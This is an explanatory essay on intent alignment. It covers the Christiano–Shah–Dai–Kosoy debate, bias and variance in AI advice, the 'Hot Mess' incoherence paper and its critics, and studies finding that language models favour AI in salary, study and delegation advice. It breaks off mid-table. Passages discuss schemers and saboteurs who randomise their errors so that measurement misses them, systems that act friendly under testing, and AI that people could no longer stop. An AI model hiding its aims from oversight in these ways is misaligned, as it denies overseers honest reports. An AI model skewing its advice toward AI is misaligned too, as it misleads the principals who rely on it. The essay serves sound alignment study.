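# Systematic bias and honest error in intent alignment

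## What intent alignment means and how it treats mistakes

In AI safety research, an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organization it acts for. The definition doesn't require the system to succeed, so an intent-aligned system can still give bad advice. It is harder to judge whether a system is intent-aligned when its bad advice keeps erring in the same direction.

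Suppose the manager of an insurance firm's claims department asks an AI model whether to automate the department. She wants whatever would be best for the firm and its customers. The model reviews her figures and recommends automation, where a careful human consultant would have called it a toss-up. It leans toward yes because of its post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when the developer uses examples, ratings and rewards to shape it into an assistant. Perhaps the people who rated its answers liked enthusiasm about AI, or the worked examples included many automation projects that went well and few that went badly. This could happen without anyone intending it. Over a thousand such questions, the model would recommend delegation (handing a task or a decision from people to an AI system) more often than the evidence supports. Researchers have measured leanings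 of roughly this kind in current models.

One could say that the model is trying to help her and getting it wrong. That would be an honest error, a mistake made while sincerely trying to serve the principal, and the remedy would be better knowledge or judgement. Or one could say that the model is in some sense trying to get work handed to AI and her question merely gives it an opportunity, in which case its motives are at fault. Whether the model is intent aligned depends on which description is right, and the people who first debated the concept disagreed about how to tell.

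### Christiano's definition

The definition of intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), a post he wrote while a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He knew this was narrower than other uses of the word, since it covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing but not working out what the right thing is.

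His model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. That assistant is aligned with H, and an AI that stood in the same relation to its operator would count as a solution to the alignment problem. The assistant can still go wrong in several ways:

- They may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
- They may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect.
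- They may see the side effect but know too little about H's preferences to recognise it as bad.
- They may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

The last item, building an unaligned AI, could be a disaster, but under the definition it still counts as an honest error if the builder meant well. It is also the item closest to the manager's case, since an adviser who sincerely recommends handing work to an AI system may be recommending a bad system.

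On this account, learning more about H makes an assistant better at its job but not more aligned. Christiano did add that an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with H may be too limited for the question of alignment to mean anything.

He also called his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI system. He thought it a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it is wrong to say that people are trying to maximise their fitness. Similarly, proof that the developer's ratings had rewarded answers in favour of automation would not by itself show that the manager's adviser is trying to bring automation about. The ratings might have left it with a false belief that automation usually works.

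Christiano later settled on the name "intent alignment" for this property, and in a 2021 interview with Filan he defined it in nearly the same words. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *intent alignment seems incoherent* says that people now mostly use the term to mean an AI that does what some person or small group wants, often with an implied "in the short term", and that the original definition is the broadest they know of. The original definition applies here because the manager wants more than a quick answer to the question she typed.

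### Two readings of "what H wants"

"Trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous, and Christiano used two terms from philosophy to say which sense he meant. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant aims to do whatever H wants and has to find out what that is. On the *de re* reading, the assistant aims to do the particular things H actually wants.

In Christiano's example, A goes to the store to buy apples because A thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do what H wants but is mistaken about what that is. On the de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. Christiano intended the de dicto reading, so A is aligned in his sense. He thought the de re reading was defensible but liked it less, because under it many more problems would be alignment problems.

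An adviser can also be aligned de re but not de dicto. Suppose an adviser recommends automation to every manager who asks, and one of them would choose automation if she knew all the facts. The adviser is aligned with her de re, because it is trying to bring about the thing she wants, but not de dicto, because her wishes played no part in the recommendation. Whether a recommendation is good or bad is therefore weak evidence about the adviser's motives.

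Christiano thought the word "wants" was even more problematic than "trying". In the comments under the post, he explained that he meant an idealised want that is hard to define, rather than whatever someone would say if asked today. He pointed out that, in ordinary English, a helper has made a mistake if they fail to notice or mention a consideration that would totally change your view of what you want. An adviser that leaves out the main risk of automation has made a mistake by that standard, even if the manager is pleased with its advice. It is still an open question whether the omission is a failure of competence or of motive.

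An aligned AI would also try to learn what H wants in the way H would want it to. It would decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It may also misjudge when H would welcome an interruption, and so never ask a question it should have asked. An adviser with too much confidence in automation would see little reason to check with the manager, so its bias could also keep it from asking the questions that might have exposed that bias.

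### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, restated the proposal in a comment as a motivation–competence split, which divides the whole task of building helpful AI into two parts. The first is to build a system that is trying to do what we want, and the second is to make it competent enough to succeed.

He contrasted it with an older division, which first defines the desired behaviour and then works out how to obtain it. The first step usually means specifying a utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are, and the second means building a machine that maximises the score. A small mistake has different effects under the two divisions. If someone scores a claims department by the number of claims it closes per hour and forgets to count wrongful refusals, a powerful optimiser will refuse every claim because refusing is fast. Shah cited Goodhart's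 law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises hard for it, as the reason a slightly wrong definition can have very bad results. A system that is trying to help but understands claims handling poorly should do less damage, since it has reason to listen when customers complain.

Shah expected incompetence in general to cause small problems but seldom big ones. He was also hopeful about slightly faulty motivation, because a system that is nearly right and accepts correction might move closer to what people want, though he added that a lot depends on what "slightly" means. He also argued from human beings, saying that he could imagine a person legitimately trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the optimal behaviour for his goals or who could carry it out. He admitted that the split between motivation and competence is informal, whereas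 the older division has the mathematics of utility maximisation behind it, and that nobody had done much work using the newer split.

Shah and Christiano both thought motivation was the more urgent half of the problem. Shah argued that a system that tries to do what we want is much less likely to cause something like human extinction, though it still could, for instance by building an unaligned successor. Christiano thought the problems he had left out were much less urgent and probably called for quite different techniques. In the conversation with Filan, he compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee and said the real trouble is how many there could be. He imagined ten for every human, doing almost all of the important thinking. People would find it hard to take the work back, because they would have no comparably efficient alternative and because the systems could by then stop them. Whether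 biased advisers could help bring this about is a separate dispute.

All of this was based on the view that mistakes are usually limited and that a well-meaning system will help to correct them, not on observations of real AI advisers. The early critics doubted that view.

### Wei Dai: urgent problems filed under competence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, thought the split was useful and Shah's account of it was very good, but he objected to the label "urgent". As he saw it, the split moved problems he considered crucial from "alignment" to "competence", implying that they mattered less.

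Dai argued most forcefully that an AI with good intentions might corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to think human values would hold up better. The AI might give people power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might invent pleasures that some parts of human motivation cannot resist. It might, at our request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case the AI is trying to help, so it counts as aligned under the definition.

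Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to promote or demote a line of research by implication, and he said he should not have written that the excluded problems were less urgent. He still held that opinion, and he gave estimates to support it. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within twenty subjective years at more than one in three, and guessed that in those scenarios alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future, or about 0.3% a year overall. He thought work on how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought well-motivated AI that corrupts human values was about as great a risk as badly motivated AI, and put both risks above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period. Both men indicated that their figures were guesses, and neither changed the other's view much.

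Shah replied that a well-motivated AI could probably be brought to see that it should help people understand their own values and hold off on irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Shah returned to his workplace analogy, saying that most employees have a sense of what they may do on their own initiative and what needs their manager's approval. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, because that takes a great deal of competence, which the AI may not have time to acquire.

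Part of the disagreement was over what "alignment" means. Dai preferred a wider definition, which he found on the website Arbital and associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had helped popularise the term. This definition covers everything involved in developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano asked whether that would include making an AI better at predicting the world, in which case the word would no longer distinguish alignment from capability. Dai said it would, at least for predictions where a bad error could be catastrophic. Under his definition, a skewed forecast of how well delegation will go could be an alignment problem whatever the motives behind it.

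The exchange still supports treating a problem's importance separately from its classification. Christiano's definition may well require counting the adviser's bias as a problem of competence, but one can still think it is among the more dangerous things about the adviser. Shah said he would support using the split between intent and competence without ranking them by importance, though he suspected it was too late to separate the two ideas.

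### Vanessa Kosoy: where a mistake ends

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, went further than Dai. In a review of *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* and the discussion that followed, she argued that "trying" is too loosely defined to support the split.

Kosoy's example was inverse reinforcement learning. Such a system observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function (a rule that scores each outcome) under which that behaviour would make sense. It then acts to score highly under that rule. Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how they choose, for instance that they usually pick what they prefer. Kosoy asked what happens when the assumption is false.

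In an invented example, a manager's software keeps offering to automate parts of her work, and she clicks "accept" because that is the quickest way to close the window. The system assumes that someone who wants automation accepts 90% of such offers and someone who does not want it accepts 10%, so each click multiplies the odds that she wants automation by nine. If the odds start even, three clicks bring them to 729 to 1. Each step of the inference is valid given that assumption, but her clicks don't reflect her wishes, so further clicks make the system more confident in a conclusion it has no evidence for.

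It is unclear whether such a system is still trying to do what the manager wants and is simply wrong about it. Kosoy asked where the line is between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising something completely unrelated to it. Shah replied that it depends on the details, but that the system Kosoy described was not intent-aligned, though he acknowledged that the distinction was fuzzy. He was more confident that it was not corrigible, which roughly means that it would not help people notice and correct its errors. Earlier in the discussion, he had similarly said that an AI can hardly be called aligned if it takes an irreversible action when it can predict that the user would say no. This suggests looking at how a system responds to signs of its own error. But that does not settle the case of the clicks, because that system predicts that the manager would say yes.

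Kosoy also put the difficulty in a general form. Let a machine's goal be, by stipulation, whatever the user truly wants. It cannot see this directly, so it spreads its belief over candidate sets of wants $r$, with probability $P(r)$ for each, and picks the action $a$ for which

$$\sum_r P(r)\, r(a)$$

is highest. Read de dicto, this machine looks perfectly aligned, and anything bad that it does is an innocent mistake. But nothing yet constrains $P$. Put 99% of the probability on hypotheses under which the user wants the department automated, and the machine will recommend automation almost without regard to what the user says. Unless one builds in specific assumptions about what people want, Kosoy argued, such an agent "can be anything at all." The assumptions do all the work, and the good intention does none.

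Kosoy also doubted that honest errors stay small. In one of her scenarios, an AI becomes convinced that it may be inside a simulation controlled by a hostile superintelligence, and because of that belief it carries out a sophisticated plan that ruins its user. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if developers were aiming for systems that accept correction. Kosoy answered that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it is grave enough and would take long enough to solve.

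Her deepest complaint was that intent alignment seems to depend on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah agreed, but thought that with full information about a system the verdict would be fairly clear in most cases, and that an interpretation can be good evidence about safety even if it is not a proof. That position is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because nobody has full information about the manager's adviser, and a system with a moderate, steady bias may well be one of the unclear cases.

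Whether a failure counts as one of competence or motivation can depend on where one draws the edge of the system and which situations one considers. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help, connected to a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the machine working toward something destructive. Shah first called this a clear failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai pointed out that from then on the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what its user wants. Shah replied that he had been considering only the imitation. He would rather not apply the distinction to the combined system, but if pressed he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is unaligned in the situations where the human would ask such questions. Similarly,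 an adviser might reason honestly from a search tool that returns mostly flattering case studies of automation, in which case the model and the product could deserve different verdicts.

On urgency, Shah defended intent alignment as the better bet. Suppose you must say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin gave more heads or more tails, and you can see the results only through a machine you build. One design is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Another is flawless, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine is the better plan because it gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while trying to build the flawless one gives you a 75% chance of being right if you guess whenever it isn't ready. The easy machine, however, misreads heads and tails alike. The manager's adviser is closer to a machine that misreads only tails, which would be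 right slightly more often than the easy machine but would answer "heads" every time it was wrong.

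## Random error, systematic error and motive

If a machine misreads heads and tails equally often, its errors partly cancel, but if it misreads only tails, they all go in the same direction. Statisticians divide error into bias, or systematic error, which stays the same over repeated trials, and variance, which changes from one trial to the next. Because bias is steady, it can look like the result of an aim, and some researchers have interpreted it that way.

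### Two advisers with the same error

Let $\theta$ be what delegating some task is truly worth, $X$ an adviser's estimate of it, and $m$ the average of that adviser's estimates over many trials. The usual measure of error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{E[(X-\theta)^2]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(m-\theta)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E[(X-m)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

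This follows from writing $X-\theta$ as $(X-m)+(m-\theta)$, squaring it and averaging. The cross term, $2(m-\theta)(X-m)$, averages to zero because $m$ is the average of $X$, which leaves the two terms on the right.

Suppose the claims manager asks what delegating a task would be worth on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true answer is 50. Adviser A's estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so A has no bias and a variance of 100. Adviser B says 60 every time, so B has no variance and a squared bias of 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100, so they look equally good if that is the only measure.

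The difference appears when the manager collects more opinions. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$ but does not change the bias, so the average of a hundred advisers like A has an error of 1, while the average of a hundred like B still has an error of 100.

The difference between A and B also shows when she needs a yes-or-no answer. Suppose she should delegate only if the task scores above 55, because switching has its own downsides. If the task's true worth is 50, she should keep it in-house. A single estimate from A lands above 55 and wrongly recommends delegation about 31% of the time, while B makes that mistake every time.

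Most real advisers make both kinds of error. Adviser C below has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 6, which again gives an error of 100.

| Adviser | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error of the average of 100 | Wrong "yes" from one adviser | Wrong "yes" from the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 31% | under 1 in a million |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
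| C | 64 | 36 | 100 | 64.36 | 69% | practically 100% |

Averaging makes C's estimates more accurate but its recommendations worse. C's estimates fell below the line at 55 only because of scatter, which averaging removes. Something similar happens when a user asks a language model the same question many times and takes the majority answer. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of such a vote converges to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If the model's most common answer about the claims department is a mistaken yes, asking again only makes that answer look more certain.

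### One model, many users

Human consultants have leanings too, but they don't all have the same one. Suppose a hundred insurers each hire their own consultant, and the consultants' leanings vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A typical firm's advice is about 10 points off, but the errors largely cancel across the hundred firms, so their total has a standard deviation of only 100 points. If all the firms instead consult one model whose leaning comes from the same spread, no single firm can expect worse advice than before. But the variance across consultants has been replaced by one bias that every firm shares, so the errors no longer cancel and their total has a standard deviation of 1,000 points.

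That matters when the harm depends on the total. A firm that automates by mistake can hire its claims handlers back, but this would be harder if every insurer had made the same mistake in the same year. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) examines a case from farming, in which many farms follow one recommender and its errors make them over-apply or under-apply fertiliser together. The paper models the cost of the combined imbalance as growing with its square. If the insurers' costs grew the same way, the tenfold larger total in their example would cost a hundred times as much.

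A firm could try to escape the shared error by consulting a different company's model. The evidence so far suggests that this helps less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.77 on average, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For $N$ advisers whose errors correlate at $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent advisers is

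$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Three models correlated at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three people correlated at 0.2 to about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough. Correlation also measures only how errors rise and fall together from question to question. If every model overrated delegation by the same 10 points on every question, that shared error would not affect the correlation.

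The same pattern appears in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average, as the decomposition assumes. But the models' averages were wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83 between models, or 0.60 to 0.69 after allowing for a common trend with the size of the quantity. Averaging over 15 models would have shrunk independent errors almost fourfold, but it did not shrink these errors at all. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

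A shared adviser may not be bad in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine several objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of one type. They doubt, for instance, that it raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. A shared bias also has one source, so a developer who finds it can correct it for every user at once. But users will have trouble finding it themselves, because a manager who compares notes with others will see that they all got the same advice and may well take that as confirmation.

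### Reading bias as misalignment

So far bias has been a fact about an adviser's answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the same decomposition to address a question about what AI systems pursue. They wanted to know whether capable systems will fail by steadily working toward a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They matched bias-dominated failures with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective" and variance-dominated failures with incoherence. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance's share of the total error:

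$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

It runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. On a single question like the manager's, adviser A would score 1, B 0 and C 0.36.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs graded by unit tests, and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question from the same trained model. In textbook treatments, the model is instead retrained many times, so random differences between training runs count as variance. When the model is held fixed, anything the developer's choices put into it counts as bias, which suits the case of the manager's adviser.

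Their firmest finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Even on a single question, answers that took more reasoning than usual varied more than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change, as the theory predicts.

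From this they concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary of the work, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

This conclusion offers little comfort about the manager's adviser. Hägele and colleagues divided bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developer intended. They believed the second part was negligible in their own tasks, because a multiple-choice question has an answer key. Where the objective is badly specified, they worried that this part would come to dominate the error as models improve. If raters reward enthusiasm about AI, a more capable model will learn to supply it more reliably. There is also no answer key for what delegation is worth to a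 particular firm, so nobody can calculate the bias.

Critics disputed whether the measure supports the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a system is inclined to do. The smallest models in the step-by-step experiment had the largest bias because they couldn't follow the procedure, and nobody would call that misalignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available options than a short one, so the extra scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

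Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a fault in the measure itself. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues combined a model's answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together and so punishes any option that some answers rule out. Suppose a model answers A eight times and B once. Each answer puts almost all its probability on one letter, and after the multiplication A has about two billion times the weight of B. The "average" answer is then simply the most common one. When the most common answer is correct, the bias is zero and the whole error counts as variance, however rare the slips are. Graham and colleagues ran invented cases through the original code to show the effect:

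- Eight right answers out of nine gave an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum.
- Eight identical wrong answers out of nine gave 0.125.
- Three answers for each of three options, which is what a model guessing at random might produce, gave 0.940.

So a nearly perfect model gets a higher score for incoherence than one that guesses. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose there are ten questions, and each model answers each question ten times. A weak model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right eight times out of ten on the rest. It has 10 answers that differ from its most common ones and 60 wrong answers, for a score of 0.17. A stronger model gives one wrong answer on each of five questions and none on the others. It has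 5 answers that differ and 5 wrong answers, so it scores 1, about six times as high as the weak model, even though its answers vary half as often.

When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to three families of open models, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest, even on the hardest questions. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are sometimes more incoherent. It bears less directly on the finding about reasoning length, which also appeared on the software tasks, where error was calculated differently. The decomposition is still valid, since a model that is right eight times in nine has no bias toward a wrong answer, but variance's share of the error is not a reliable sign of how consistently a model behaves.

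Graham and colleagues also asked 16 commercial chat models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose questions where ambiguity or indifference would not easily explain a contradiction. The models took about 1.06 distinct positions per question on average. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't prove that the models are consistent in general. When a model takes the same wrong position all 20 times, its error on that question is entirely bias.

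### The thermometer and the saboteur

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has a bias of two degrees and almost no variance. Its error-incoherence is close to 0, the value that Hägele and colleagues describe in their summary as analogous to classic misalignment risk. But the thermometer has no intent to mislead. Its scale may have been printed slightly too low on the glass. RobertM made a similar point with a broken model that always gives the same answer, and with a rock. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the broken model is coherent by their definition, but said that the measure is undefined for a rock, which has no objective to compare its outcomes with. That objection doesn't apply to the thermometer, because its readings have a clear target, the true temperature.

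Language models have biases of this sort too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Because their errors overlapped, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes these errors to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive but incorrect option. The consistency of the errors is therefore not a good reason to infer that the models want to mislead people about Colombian law.

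These legal errors have no common direction, whereas the adviser's errors all favour AI. That pattern narrows the possible explanations, because unrelated misconceptions would not all favour the same side. But a single misconception can bias many answers in the same direction, as the misprinted scale biases every reading. An adviser that overestimates how often automation projects succeed will do so in insurance, accounting and logistics.

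The opposite case is a saboteur, an employee who wants the firm to plan badly. He estimates the value of each task honestly and then adds a random error, as often upward as downward. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, his estimates are statistically identical to adviser A's. He has no bias and an error-incoherence of 1, even though his errors are deliberate. Random error suits him because the firm could learn to correct a constant overestimate of 10 points, but not an error that changes unpredictably. A commenter on RobertM's post noted more generally that the best play in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would look heavily incoherent by this measure.

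Sohl-Dickstein held that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", since it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody else wants. This is true of the saboteur in one sense, because anyone who measured the firm's losses instead of his estimates would find them consistently higher than they should be. But whether he has a bias depends on which quantity one measures, and one would know to measure the losses only if one already suspected his aim.

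The saboteur doesn't need a bias, because bad planning serves him whichever way it errs. Someone who wants a particular result has less choice about the direction of his errors. Another commenter argued that a capable system with the wrong objective will not randomise unless randomising serves that objective at least as well as the best fixed choice. An adviser has a competing aim if its behaviour is organised to bring about something other than what its principal wants. If that aim is to get more work delegated to AI, the adviser can advance it only by favouring delegation more than the evidence does. This motive should therefore produce a bias toward delegation, but several innocent causes would produce one too.

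Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of advisers have such an aim. A test would find a bias toward delegation in 95% of those advisers, and in half of the others because of how their developers trained them. Finding the bias raises the probability of the aim from 5% to about 9%, while finding no bias lowers it to about 0.5%. On these assumptions, finding no bias is much stronger evidence against the aim than finding one is for it. That evidence is weaker if the adviser can recognise a test, and RobertM pointed out that deceptive systems would look friendly while anyone was measuring them.

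A systematic error must have a stable cause, because chance errors don't lean the same way over a thousand questions. The cause might be a false belief, a habit that raters rewarded, an instruction from the developer or a competing aim, and the size and steadiness of the bias don't show which. Decomposing an adviser's errors also can't show what it knows about its own bias, and the argument that a sincere adviser would have corrected any error it could predict depends on that knowledge.

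## Evidence that language models favour AI in their advice

The claims manager's adviser is invented, but researchers have tested whether real models lean toward AI by asking them what to study and invest in, what jobs pay, whom to trust with a task and which of two products to recommend. Most of these experiments found some lean toward AI, though its size depends on the model and on how the researchers asked. The experiment closest to the manager's question found a lean away from AI.

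### AI at the top of the list

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, seven with open weights and four proprietary. Several came out in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None could search the web, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where possible.

The researchers began with 100 requests for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and startups, made up of 20 questions in five wordings each. One example was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" No request mentioned AI. Each model gave five recommendations in order, without explanations, and the researchers counted an item as AI if it contained a term such as "machine learning" or "LLM".

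AI appeared in 75.18% of the lists. Where it appeared, its highest entry had an average rank of 1.23, so it usually came first. The four areas differed a good deal:

| Area | Lists that include AI | Average rank of AI when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.27% | 1.02 |
| Study | 98.55% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61.45% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41.45% | 1.32 |

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias, because no authoritative list shows how often AI ought to appear. Putting AI first may be a good answer to a question about the best startup sectors in 2026. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the experiment measured the models' average answer $m$ but had no true value $\theta$ to subtract from it.

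The requests may also have contributed to the result. All of them asked for the top, best, strongest, leading or most promising options at the moment, and the researchers cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Ten of the 25 startup requests asked for software ideas, for which an AI product is an obvious answer.

### Estimates with a recorded answer

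To show a bias, the researchers needed questions with known answers. One source was the wage records that US employers file to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. They selected 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched so that both groups had the same mix of years, occupation codes, states, industries and wage levels. One of the 11 models tested, Qwen3.6-27B, had labelled the job titles as AI or non-AI. A human expert who checked 200 titles agreed with 95% of its labels, and leaving that model out of the test barely changed the result.

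Each model saw a job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions, and estimated the yearly salary. On average, the models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.03% and for other jobs by 3.51%, a difference of 7.52 percentage points after adjustment for the matching. The comparison group is needed because a model that overestimates every salary by the same percentage isn't favouring AI. The difference favoured AI jobs in all 11 models, ranging from 4.59 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

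Matched jobs can still differ in ways the records don't capture, so the researchers also ran a controlled version. They took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, and presented each job's details once under each of the pair's two titles, keeping everything else the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17% on average.

Some increase was justified, since the AI jobs in these pairs had salaries 2.66% higher in the records. Dividing one by the other gives the excess:

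$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} \approx 1.073$$

The models therefore raised their estimates by about 7.3% more than the recorded difference supports. If they estimated $150,000 for a job under its ordinary title, they would add about $15,000 for the AI title, while the records support adding about $4,000.

There are two reasons for caution about that figure. First, the researchers swapped the whole job title, not just the word "AI", so a new title could also suggest a more senior or more technical job, and nobody knows what the job would have paid under it. Second, the paper compares the estimates with the prevailing wage, which under US visa rules is roughly the average for similar workers in an occupation and area, not the salary of one particular job. If employers pay AI specialists well above that average, the records understate the premium and the models are less wrong than they look. The conclusion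 that the 10.17% increase is excessive therefore depends on the benchmark, though the increase itself does not.

A general bias towards high technology could also explain the salary results. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared AI degree programmes only with 15 related kinds of computing programme, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme awarded in a given year, based on the institution's type, size and location and the number of credentials the programme had awarded the year before.

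The data consisted of 608 yearly records, half of them for AI programmes. In 209 of them the true number was zero, which makes a percentage error impossible to calculate, so the researchers added one to both the estimate $\hat{y}$ and the true number $y$:

$$e = \log\frac{1+\hat{y}}{1+y}$$

If a programme awarded 9 degrees and a model estimated 12, the ratio inside the logarithm is 13/10, or 1.3. After matching, this ratio was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for the other computing programmes. It was 38.94% higher when the comparison was limited to computer science, though that left only 84 records.

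This evidence is weaker than the salary evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.80% to 46.32%, and the estimate was positive for every model but clearly distinguishable from zero for only six. The average falls to 18.84% without Claude Sonnet 5 (91.73%) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (73.54%). Among programmes with a record from the previous year, it falls to 14.57%, with an interval that comes close to zero. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from new AI programmes, whose first graduating classes are hard to guess. When each year was analysed separately, only the 2024 result was statistically significant.

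Still, both sets of estimates have an answer key, and all 11 models erred in AI's favour on both.

### Stated trust and actual bets

A model could overrate AI careers and still advise a firm to keep its work with people rather than hand it to AI. The study closest to testing delegation builds on research about algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even when it outperforms a human expert. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted two experiments on people to test whether language models share this tendency. One experiment asked the models whether they trust human experts or algorithms, and the other had them choose between the two.

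The main results come from mid-2024 and cover eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. To measure stated trust, each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. It did this 100 times per task, with no information about how well either performed. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.68 points (Llama 3 70B). Five models favoured the human on every task, while the people in the original experiment had favoured the human on 77% of tasks.

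For the choice, each model received ten past cases of a task such as diagnosing heart disease, with the human expert's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome for each. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them to get the next case right. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better record would have chosen each predictor half of the time.

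The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks. They chose it 69.9% of the time when predicting student performance and 69.6% when predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest. When the researchers ran two of the tasks with two algorithms instead of a human and an algorithm, the models had no consistent preference, which suggests that the "human" and "algorithm" labels caused it. The models tended to bet against human experts even though they rated them as more trustworthy, and often did so when the record they were shown favoured the human.

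In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments on six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The bets improved greatly. The table gives the chance of betting on the better predictor, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's regressions for a typical task:

| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
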